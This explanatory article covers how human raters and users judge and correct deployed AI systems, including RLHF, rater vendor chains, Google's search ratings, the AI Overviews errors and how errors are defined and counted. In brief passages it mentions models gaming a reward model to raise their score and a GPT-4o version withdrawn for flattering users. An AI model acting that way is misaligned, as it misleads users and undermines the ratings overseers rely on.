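# Human feedback labour in deployed AI systems, and who decides what counts as an error

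## How people check AI systems after release

Feedback labour is the human work of judging and correcting what an AI system produces. Some of it is unpaid, as when a chatbot user presses a thumbs-down button under a bad answer. Raters do much of the rest. Companies pay them, usually through a contractor, to read a system's output and record a judgement about it. The work starts before release and continues afterwards, because when millions of people use a system, some ask questions that nobody tried beforehand. Someone also has to decide what counts as an error, and the person who notices a mistake often has no authority to declare it one or fix it.

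### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, reports that the training text for its model Claude Opus 5 was more than ten trillion tokens. A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

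Post-training turns this into an assistant. People write examples of good replies for the model to imitate, and then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the step at which ratings enter. A rater sees one question and two answers from the model, and picks the better answer. The developer collects a large number of these choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

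P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and at two points higher it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

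A few thousand people's choices can therefore shape answers that none of them will see. The reward model learns what raters preferred, which matches the truth only as far as the raters recognised it. The preferences are also not wholly the raters' own, because the client decides what they should look for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company Alphabet, describes the aim of this training as fitting a system to "the preferences of clients". Developers now also take some of the reward signal from programs that test an answer and from other AI models.

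### Release, and why wrong answers remain

Deployment means making a trained model available to outsiders in a chatbot, on a search page, or inside another company's product. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the rest of that conversation may improve, but the next user still gets the uncorrected model. To make a lasting change, the developer has to train a new version or alter something around the model, such as its standing instructions or the sources it can search.

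Chatbots give wrong answers for several reasons. Pretraining favours likely text, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one, especially on obscure subjects where the training text was sparse or contradictory. Later training can encourage guessing if a confident mistake is penalised no more than an admission of ignorance. Raters add errors when they give high marks to persuasive but false answers. The world also changes after training ends. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, the point after which the models have no information from training. A chatbot can search the web for newer information, but it then picks up any mistakes in the pages it uses. John P. Nelson argued in a 2023 essay that released language models would continue to need human feedback.

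### Who gives the feedback

Users are the largest group, and many of them take part without meaning to. Anthropic says it may train on chats and coding sessions if a user reports a fault, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise chooses to allow it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a broader policy, under which the company may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. On the EU form, OpenAI reported using data from its other services to train the model, but not data from the model itself. It dated the summary one day before the model went on sale in the EU. What people typed to earlier systems could therefore help to train GPT-6 Astra, but their complaints about GPT-6 Astra can only affect a later release.

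Contract raters do the systematic checking. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed workers with job titles such as search quality rater, AI trainer and internet safety evaluator, who work on both unreleased systems and those already in use. They write prompts and check the replies against a benchmark, or try to provoke biased, invented or toxic replies, which is known as red-teaming. Anthropic describes similar jobs for the workers it engages through data work platforms, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. Sometimes a rater has only a scale on which to record what is wrong with an answer, and some raters in the union's study were frustrated that they could not give nuanced feedback that might have improved the tool.

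Some answers need a specialist to check them. Only a lawyer, for example, can tell whether a model has correctly described what a contract clause does, so developers pay specialists as well as laypeople. OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" to create data representing real office and professional work. Much of the specialists' work is writing example answers rather than marking bad ones, but an expert's answer can easily become the standard for marking other answers.

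The developer's own staff are the smallest group and have the most power. They use versions that nobody outside the company has seen, and Anthropic may include data from that use in training. They also write or approve the guidelines for everyone else, and only they can change the model.

### From developer to worker

Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, offered customers who wanted human judgements a choice of an open crowd, a vendor company or their own private workforce, according to its manual *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Vendors often get workers through other firms. The 160 US workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity named 28 vendors as employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese group Hitachi, employs some of its raters directly and gets others from at least seven staffing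 firms. A person judging Google's output may have a contract with Digitive, which supplies workers to GlobalLogic, which in turn works for Google. AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity suspect that this arrangement lets GlobalLogic make the staffing firms bid against one another.

The survey cannot show how common such chains are, because its organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, after a trial among union members, and no public data give the size of the global workforce. Older fieldwork found the same structure elsewhere. Gray and Suri (2019), who call such hidden labour "ghost work", describe Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore who found tasks on Microsoft's internal platform through an outsourcing company that supplied the platform's staff. One task was to decide whether a phrase was adult content. Kala asked her teenage sons for help because she considered them better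 qualified. Together they decided that "chick flick" was not adult content, and Microsoft received their answer as a click on "no".

Such checks can also happen while a customer waits. In an example with invented names, Gray and Suri describe an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard, so his morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. Uber's software suspends his account and sends the two pictures to CrowdFlower, a platform that sold access to a crowd of workers. A woman in Hyderabad compares the faces before a timer runs out and clicks "okay". Her answer reaches Uber within seconds, and the driver can pick up his passenger. Gray and Suri estimate that such interventions occur in one of every hundred US Uber pickups, or about 13,000 a day. If the worker's answer failed a programmed check, she went unpaid. She had no meaningful way to complain, and the system had no channel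 for an explanation.

### From search results to chatbots

Search engines relied on this kind of work before chatbots did, and still do. Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater at Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows him the results side by side. He said he ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. RLHF uses the same kind of comparison, but with a chatbot's answers instead of search results.

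Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a general market for small human tasks, in November 2005. An AWS blog post from that month, *Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, dates the public test to the evening of 2 November. The service was named after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player inside. Businesses, known as requesters, posted tasks, and workers did them for a few cents each. The new feature was that a developer could write software to send out a question, collect a person's answer and pay for it without a manager. Krista Pawloski, who began by tagging photographs there in 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that requesters used pseudonyms. She once had to say "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day, and inferred from this who the client was.

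Much of the early work on Mechanical Turk supplied training data, but Amazon also advertised the platform for what it called human-in-the-loop work, using people's feedback to help validate and retrain a model. Amazon tried to reposition the platform in 2018 as a tool for labelling AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. By then it had competitors, and chatbots later changed what buyers wanted. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) describes the newer firms as selling curated workforces and expert annotation, whereas Amazon had sold tasks at a few cents apiece. The article also cites a 2023 Swiss study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI models to do the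 tasks.

In July 2026 Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers from 30 July, but said existing users "will not be impacted by this change". On 25 August news broke that the service would close on 30 September. Krystal Kauffman, a worker and organiser who had relied on the platform for a living, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard from one another. Amazon emailed workers on 27 August, thanking them for their part in the platform's "journey".

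Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) deal mainly with money. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished tasks, after which approval was automatic. Workers had until the same date to confirm how they wanted to be paid. On 12 November, after the workers' deadline had passed, Amazon extended it to 30 November. The closure of Mechanical Turk also removed its workers from two other Amazon services, Ground Truth and Augmented AI, so companies that had used those workers there to review a model's output needed other reviewers.

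Amazon explained that it regularly evaluates its services and had made the decision "following an assessment", but it did not say what the assessment found. The Next Web noted in August that Amazon had also not said how many workers were still active or whether it would offer them anything. The familiar figure of 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's product documentation and is not a recent count. The FAQs list no replacement. Pawloski's explanation in In These Times is that Amazon had been quietly divesting for years while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took its share of the market. That fits with the July decision to add no new features, but it is a worker organiser's interpretation and Amazon has not confirmed it.

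### One wrong answer, from the screen to a fix

Companies check live systems in different ways, and an invented case shows where people may be involved. An island ferry that used to carry bicycles free began charging six euros for them in September. In October, a woman planning a weekend trip asks a chatbot about taking her bicycle. The chatbot, whose training data end in June, does not search the web and replies that bicycles travel free. If she never makes the trip, there may be no record that the answer was wrong. But she goes, pays at the quay, and that evening reopens the conversation, presses thumbs-down and types that bikes now cost six euros.

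When a user flags an answer about a ferry charge, the developer receives the flag along with many others. Software groups them by topic, and an employee, or a rule an employee wrote, decides which groups a person should review. A lone complaint about a ferry may well never be reviewed. But suppose someone notices a run of complaints about fares and opening hours and sends a sample, including the ferry complaint, to a vendor, which passes it to raters at a staffing firm. One rater finds the new charge on the ferry company's website and marks the answer inaccurate. Another finds an old timetable that still lists free carriage and marks the answer correct. A third thinks the answer was right when training ended, but finds nothing in the guidelines about such cases. A team leader at the vendor or an employee of the developer has to decide, and that decision becomes the label.

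After the reply is labelled an error, staff still have to work out what went wrong and choose a remedy. They could make the chatbot search the web whenever someone asks about a price, or change its standing instructions so that it gives the date of its information. For the next round of training, they could have raters compare two replies to similar questions, one that states a fare flatly and one that checks the operator's page first. This would train the model to check fares but would not teach it the correct one. Or staff may decide that a six-euro error does little harm and work on errors about medicines instead. If they do change something, staff or raters test the new version on the old questions, and on some that the chatbot used to get right, to see whether the change has caused new errors. The woman who reported the fare will probably never hear what they decided.

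## How human judgements are used to measure, flag and correct errors

Developers use people's judgements of AI output to measure, flag and correct errors. Measuring means judging a sample of answers to estimate how often the system errs. Flagging means reporting a single answer that may be wrong. Correcting means changing the system so that it answers differently. The ferry passenger flagged an answer, and only the developer's staff could correct it. The raters saw only a batch of complaints, so nobody measured how often the chatbot gets fares wrong. A company can track an error rate for years without lowering it, or fix one embarrassing answer without finding out how many similar ones remain.

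### Measuring with a sample

To estimate an error rate, staff first decide which answers it should cover, such as everything the chatbot wrote in one week. They draw questions at random from the logs and send the answers to raters with the guidelines. If several raters judge the same answer, a majority vote or a senior rater settles disagreements. The estimated error rate is the share of sampled answers that fail the standard.

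A purely random sample contains few examples from small slices, so staff often sample those more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's questions are everyday ones and 5% are medical, and raters judge 500 answers of each kind. They find 10 errors among the everyday answers (2%) and 60 among the medical ones (12%). Simply adding these up gives 70 errors in 1,000 answers, or 7%. That is far too high, because medical questions make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. Weighting each slice by its share of the traffic gives the right figure:

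overall error rate = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%

The best-documented example of such measurement is Google Search, because the US government sued Google for monopolising search and the company's engineers had to testify. Pandu Nayak, the vice president responsible for search quality, described the system at a hearing in October 2023, and the news service The Capitol Forum (2023) published the transcript. Google had about 16,000 raters around the world, who had to read its public, 160-page search quality rater guidelines and take a test on them. For a sample of queries, they then judged how relevant each result was and how reliable its source was. Google combined these judgements into a score for each query, and the query scores into a score for the whole sample. It calls this final score information satisfaction, or IS, and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100.

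Nayak admitted that it is hard to define what one point of IS means. As a yardstick, he said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. Google had also tested whether the score matters to users, by comparing changes in IS with changes in how much people searched. Within the range it tried, the two moved together, although users could not have known that anything had changed. This is some evidence that raters' judgements track what people find useful, but weaker evidence that they track accuracy, since people may happily return to a search engine that misinforms them.

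Nayak objected to using free click data in place of Google's paid raters because counting clicks rewards clickbait. When Google improved the quality of pages in its results, experiments on live users tended to come out slightly worse, because people went looking for the enticing headlines that had moved down the page.

Ratings measure only the results that staff choose to show raters. In its plans for 2021, Google set a separate IS goal for the "next billion users", in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, where a worldwide average could have hidden poor results. But Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, testified that it ran all its rater experiments with mobile results. In its trial slides, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) argued that this understated the quality of Microsoft's search engine Bing, and quoted an exhibit from August 2020, "On Desktop, Google is comparable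 to Bing". Nayak had put Google's lead at three to four points. He also recalled an older study in which only about 6% of queries leaned towards mobile and another 6% towards desktop, so device may have little effect on what people ask. It could still affect how good the two search engines' pages look, and Fox did not know what the gap would be on desktop.

### Comparing two versions

Staff often need to know whether a proposed change is an improvement, which takes less work to determine than an error rate. Google tests changes with the two-version comparisons that the search rater Kirn Gill II described. Sullivan, Google's public liaison for Search, writes in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (2020) that the sample might be a few hundred queries. Raters evaluate every page on both lists of results. For the query "carrot cake recipe", a rater might check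 whether the instructions are easy to follow and whether the author has cooking credentials or good reviews elsewhere. In what Google calls a side-by-side experiment, raters also state which set of results they prefer and why.

A side-by-side comparison can detect small improvements because each query serves as its own control, but it doesn't measure how often either version is wrong. If both versions return a false answer, raters may prefer the one that is better written, so a new version can win without being more accurate.

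Changes that do well with raters may then be tested on live users. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company usually first turns a feature on for 0.1% of people and compares their behaviour, including clicks and abandoned searches, with that of a control group. In 2023 it ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes. The first two figures are nearly double those Sullivan gave for 2019. Nayak testified that people at Google decide whether to launch a change after weighing the raters' verdict, the live results and the computing capacity it would need, so the raters do not make the decision themselves.

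Comparisons can also identify particular errors for engineers to work on. In April 2020, Google had raters compare its results on Covid queries with Bing's. In an email that government lawyers read out at the trial, Nayak wrote that Google had done very well overall, but that his team was "drilling into the loss cases", the queries on which Bing had won.

### Flags and the review queue

Users choose which answers to flag rather than reviewing a random sample, so flags are useful for finding rare errors but nearly useless for measuring how common errors are. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 2% are wrong. Users flag 1% of the 20,000 wrong answers and, because they dislike the tone or press the wrong button, 0.1% of the 980,000 right ones. The developer receives 200 justified flags and 980 unjustified ones, so only about 17% of the flags point to an error. If a redesign makes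 the button easier to find and users flag right and wrong answers twice as often, the number of flags doubles even though the chatbot's accuracy has not changed.

Developers therefore sort flags into a queue for review, as with the ferry complaint. Reviewers need a record of the whole conversation, the model version and any web pages it retrieved, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Complaints from outside the product need an extra check, since anyone can invent one. When Google's AI summaries drew ridicule in May 2024, many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

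Staff also have to choose which reported errors to review first. If they start with the errors that users report most often, mistakes about popular subjects come first, and a dangerous answer about a rare disease may wait. If they start with the most serious errors, someone has to judge seriousness before anyone has studied the case. Reviewing a few random items from the bottom of the queue as well is a sensible way to find errors that were ranked too low.

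When a reviewer confirms an error, staff can save the case as a test for future versions and, if similar cases accumulate, look for a shared cause. To learn how common the error is, they have to sample the system's traffic.

### Ways of correcting a live system

The table lists the main remedies. The times are approximate because companies seldom publish them, and testing can take much longer than the change itself.

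| Correction | Usual speed | Reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a query or answer | Minutes to hours | One wording, or a whole topic if a filter recognises it | Users get no answer, and a rephrased question may slip through |
| Change a source | Hours to days | Every answer that draws on that source | Good information may disappear along with the bad |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours to days | Every conversation in that product | The model may not obey, or may change its behaviour elsewhere |
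| Retrain | Days for a small adjustment, months for a new model | The whole model, including questions nobody has flagged | New errors can appear in unrelated answers |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours, if the old version is still available | Everything the update changed | Users lose the update's improvements, and old errors return |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. In the ferry case, staff could also block questions about fares or remove the old timetable from the pages the chatbot can search. Rolling back to an older model would not help, since it would also get the new fare wrong. A rollback works when an update caused the fault, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

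Google's search ranking is easier to repair than a language model. Google ranks pages by combining many signals, numerical measures such as how well a page's words match the query or how trustworthy its site appears. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim told one of the company's expert witnesses that engineers still design almost all of these signals by hand so that they know what to fix when something breaks, according to notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Kim added that Google can adjust how a signal treats unusual cases, for instance after media attention. A language model has no separate part for ferry fares that an engineer could adjust this way, so developers make many of their quick repairs outside the model, using filters, sources and instructions.

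### Do Google's ratings affect its rankings?

Google has long told the public that raters measure its search engine without directly influencing it. Sullivan wrote that a rating "does not directly impact how this page or site ranks in Search". He said Google combines the ratings to find out how well its systems are working. Google repeats the claim on the page with its 2023 figures.

In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on what Google must do to restore competition after losing the monopoly case. The court's opinion (2025) describes RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT as "ranking models that rely on two main sources of data". One is a portion of 70 days of search logs (the public version of the opinion conceals the percentage). The other is "scores generated by human raters and used by Google to measure the quality" of its unpaid search results.

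The court took this from Nayak's testimony. In the afternoon session (transcript also in The Capitol Forum, 2023), Nayak confirmed, when asked by a government lawyer, that Google trains RankEmbedBERT on clicks and queries and then fine-tunes it on the raters' IS data. That morning he had said that two other ranking models, RankBrain and DeepRank, also use IS scores. Kim said more broadly that, for most signals, engineers fit a curve to data that may include page content, clicks and "label data from human raters".

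RankEmbed represents queries and web pages as points in a mathematical space, so that a page lies close to the queries it answers. When someone searches, Google looks for pages near the query and adds them to those it has found by matching words. Fine-tuning on ratings adjusts the model's parameters so that the distances between queries and pages better reflect raters' judgements of a good match. Because the model uses the same parameters for every query and page, the adjustment also moves the points for pages that no rater has opened. Nayak said that Google feeds the output of such models into its ranking as "additional signals", which it balances against others such as page quality.

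Both statements can be true if "directly" means that Google looks up a page's rating and moves the page accordingly. A rater who gives a carrot cake recipe a low mark does not directly push that recipe down the list. Google could not work that way because, as Sullivan pointed out, people cannot keep rating hundreds of billions of changing pages. Instead, the low mark may become one of many training examples, and the next version of the model may treat recipe pages slightly differently, possibly including the one the rater marked down. Training pulls the model's output for each example towards the rater's score, so a rating may have some effect on its own page, though nobody at the trial said how much.

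Google's wording is defensible, but it leaves out an important use of the ratings, which is training. Sullivan described the ratings as a way of measuring, so most readers would have concluded that they never feed into the ranking. Google told the court that the ratings are used for correcting as well as measuring. The age of Sullivan's post does not excuse the omission, because Google used the same wording on the later page, with figures from the year Nayak testified.

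The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of another call, with Nayak, list RankEmbed among Google's primary signals trained with language models. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong impact, particularly on rare queries, for which Google has few clicks to learn from. The court noted that RankEmbed got better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of their training data. The court did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the logs, so the raters' share of the improvement is unknown.

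Training a model on ratings creates a problem when ratings are also used to measure its results. According to *What Pandu Nayak Taught Me About SEO*, a post on the blog Blind Five Year Old, Google told Australia's competition regulator that its raters measure IS "blind". Presumably, they do not know whose results they are judging, which would protect against favouritism but not against a mistake that most raters share. If raters trust polished websites too readily, a model trained on their scores will favour those websites, other raters will approve of the results, and the IS score will rise. Testing on queries that were not in the training data helps to catch a model that has memorised particular examples, but not one that has learned the raters' shared mistake. To detect that mistake, Google would need judgements based on a different standard, such as those of specialists who check the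 facts.

Ratings of web pages can also influence chatbots' answers. According to the same remedies opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), Google's FastSearch service quickly produces a short list of web results. Developers can use it through Google's cloud platform, Vertex, for grounding, which means giving a language model current documents to base its answer on. FastSearch derives mainly from RankEmbed, so a rater who judged recipe pages for Google Search may have helped decide which recipe another company's chatbot reads before it replies. Mehta found FastSearch's results less reliable than those of the full search engine.

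### The AI Overviews errors of May 2024

AI Overviews are language-model summaries that appear on Google's results page with links to their sources. Google released them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing absurd examples. One overview treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a sensible question. Others repeated jokes from discussion forums, including a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

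Google explained in a blog post that the language model had usually misread the question, missed the tone of a web page or lacked good material to draw on, and had seldom invented these answers. Few serious pages discuss eating rocks, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to it. Before launch, Google had tried to provoke bad answers and had evaluated samples of typical queries. Those samples could hardly have included this question, because practically nobody had asked Google about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. The public found and flagged the error, which did some damage to Google's reputation.

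Staff looked for patterns in the examples and made more than a dozen technical changes. Google said that these included better detection of nonsensical questions, so that they would not produce an overview, and limits on the use of satire and humour. The detector covers a class of questions, including ones nobody has asked yet. If it recognises a question about rocks as nonsensical, the user sees no overview rather than a better answer.

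Google also restricted the use of posts by ordinary users in overviews that might give misleading advice. Because this changed which sources the overviews use, it should affect bad forum advice on many subjects besides pizza. Google itself noted that forums are often a good place to find first-hand experience, so the restriction may also remove correct answers, such as a solution to an obscure plumbing problem.

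The other changes Google described concerned when an overview appears. It added restrictions for kinds of queries where overviews had not proved helpful, and refined the rules for health questions. It already aimed to show none on breaking news. These measures again withhold the summary for whole classes of queries. Google had also used a model to decide when to show a suicide helpline. Nayak had told the court that Google trained it on a small set of example queries to recognise when a searcher may be suicidal. The model has to exclude searches such as "Suicide Girls", which Nayak took to be the name of a band.

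The only measure that worked on single answers was to remove overviews that broke Google's content policies, for example because they were obscene or potentially harmful. Google otherwise rejected repairing queries one at a time, which makes sense for a service that receives billions of them a day. The changes it described were blocks and changes of source, which a company can apply within days. None involved retraining the language model that writes the overviews.

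Outsiders can't easily judge how well the changes worked, because Google published no error rate from before or after them. It said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, its older feature for quoting a web page at the top of the results, but gave no figure for either. The only figure it published was for policy violations, which it found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure leaves out overviews that were false but broke no policy. It also counts each unique query once, so a harmful overview seen by a million people counts the same as one seen by a single person.

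## What counts as an error

A figure such as Google's one in 7 million depends on what the company decides to count. An error is a failure to meet a stated standard, so nobody can calculate an error rate, or even say whether a particular answer is wrong, until someone has chosen the standard.

*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) defines errors in natural language generation (NLG) as countable instances of something that went wrong in a text. A reader finds them by comparing the text with the system's data, an outside source or the text's purpose. Some are wrong in any text, while others are wrong only in context, such as a formal sentence in a text that should be informal.

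### Five standards

People who check chatbots' answers mostly use five standards, which can conflict: the facts, a cited source, the user's instruction, the developer's policy and people's preferences. Suppose the ferry passenger had asked for a one-sentence answer, and the chatbot had found the old timetable online and replied "Bicycles travel free", with a link to it. Suppose also that the developer's policy requires a date with any price.

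| Standard | What the rater checks | Verdict on "Bicycles travel free" |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Is the statement true? | Fails, because the ferry now charges six euros |
| A cited source | Does the linked page support the statement? | Passes, because the old timetable lists free carriage |
| The user's instruction | Did the chatbot do what the user asked? | Passes, because the reply is one sentence long |
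| The developer's policy | Does the reply follow the developer's rules? | Fails, because it gives no date |
| People's preferences | Do people like it better than the alternative? | Passes if raters prefer it to a longer, more cautious reply |

A reply that gave the correct fare but linked to the old timetable would pass on the facts and fail on the source.

The choice between checking a system's output against the facts and checking it against the source data matters most when the system guesses. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people mark every mistake in 21 basketball reports that computers had written from game statistics. One kind of system would name a team's next opponent although its data contained nothing about the next game. Thomson and Reiter counted such a statement as an error only if it was false,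 because they believed this was closer to what users want. A developer who wants to know how often a system makes things up would do better to check its output against the source data, since that also catches guesses that happen to be correct.

The policy standard can leave out truth entirely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on that model's safety tests, describes standard evaluations that measure whether the final response violates the company's policies, so a response that gave the wrong ferry fare would normally pass.

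Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that researchers disagree about errors because they assume different standards without stating them. In their example, someone gives a language model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might call it correct.

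Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference world, which is what they will treat as true, and a conflict policy for when sources disagree. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Two of the ferry raters disagreed because their guidelines had no conflict policy for an old timetable and a newer page. The third rater thought the answer was right because the fare had changed after training ended. Under this definition it is still false, because a model can be wrong about something it had no way of knowing. The definition covers only facts and cited sources, so an evaluator still needs separate rules for instructions, policies and preferences.

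### Counting errors and judging how serious they are

Two people can agree that a text is wrong but count different numbers of errors in it. Thomson and Reiter's guidelines treated a score such as "30-20" as two errors if both numbers were wrong. Some annotators (people who label data) marked it as one, and the researchers changed those annotators' count to two.

Other sentences have more than one possible correction. In a hypothetical example from Thomson and Reiter, a report says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds, but those were Solomon Hill's figures, and Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. An annotator could correct two numbers or one name. The rule was to choose the correction that required the fewest changes, so this would count as one error. An automatic checker that they tested usually reported several wrong numbers in such cases. Thomson and Reiter's total of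 418 errors, about 20 per report, therefore depends partly on their counting rules.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares several models on questions from real use in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Of o3's claims, 12.7% were incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and a longer answer has more places for a mistake.

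If an answer contains n claims and each has the same independent chance p of being wrong, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on questions where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures can be right because a response can contain several claims, and it has an error if any of them is false. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 10% chance of error, it has about a 65% chance of containing an error. Cutting the chance per claim by a third, to 6.7%, lowers that to about 50%, a fall of less than a quarter. Someone who relies on the whole answer therefore benefits less from the improvement than someone who reads only one sentence of it.

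For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting one another, so it was unclear whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team chose to label longer passages because annotators agreed about them more often. As a result, it could not report how often a jury had heard the same insinuation, even though repetition probably affects jurors.

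An error count also gives a wrong date and a wrong dose the same weight unless someone judges severity. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, July 2023) reported on the guidelines for people rating Google's chatbot Bard. A sample answer in the guidelines to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google called the date "verifiably incorrect" but "minor in the context of answering the question". When judging helpfulness, raters could rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check".

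Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected that a chatbot that got details wrong would look more accurate than it was. Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody else checks the facts. A wrong release date for the film hardly affects an answer about who Jackson was, but it matters completely if the question is when the film came out. If a rater records only that the reply was helpful, the developer has no record of the false date. Recording the error and its severity separately avoids this.

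The tolerable number of errors depends on how a report is used. Thomson and Reiter suggested that a publishable sports report should have fewer than one error, and preferably 0.1 on average, whereas reports supporting medical decisions would probably need fewer than 0.001. These were their own estimates, not measurements of harm.

### Labelling mistakes and reasonable disagreement

Raters also make errors. When two raters label the same answer differently, one may have misread it, or both labels may be defensible. A majority vote treats every minority label as a mistake either way.

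*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Annotators read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first (entailment), conflicted with it (contradiction) or did neither (neutral). A rater does something similar when checking whether a web page supports a chatbot's claim. The researchers chose 500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so disagreement was more common than in ordinary data.

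In the first round, three master's students and one of the researchers independently chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The four annotators made 7,732 judgements in total.

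The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation in a second round. In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator chose entailment, but all four later rejected the explanation. Two chose neutral because the text gave no maximum price, and everyone accepted this. The fourth chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that explanation. Contradiction therefore counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation and a majority vote among them would have kept the label.

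The table compares the researchers' test with that alternative, which keeps an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| | Before checking | Accepted by its own author | Accepted by most colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, over all 500 pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
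| Average labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The researchers counted 129 of the 878 labels, about 15%, as errors. Removing them raised agreement, but pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. The original disagreement therefore included both mistakes and reasonable differences.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways to find the 129 errors without asking the annotators who had made them. They ranked all the labels by how suspicious they looked and counted the errors in the top 100. A random ranking would have about 15. The ranking based on votes from 100 crowd workers had 35, GPT-4's had 46, and the one based on the other annotators' judgements had 47. Nearly all the false alarms were acceptable labels on pairs that had more than one acceptable label. The best models are now far ahead of GPT-4 and may do better,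 but the result shows how easily a reviewer can mistake an unusual reading for an error.

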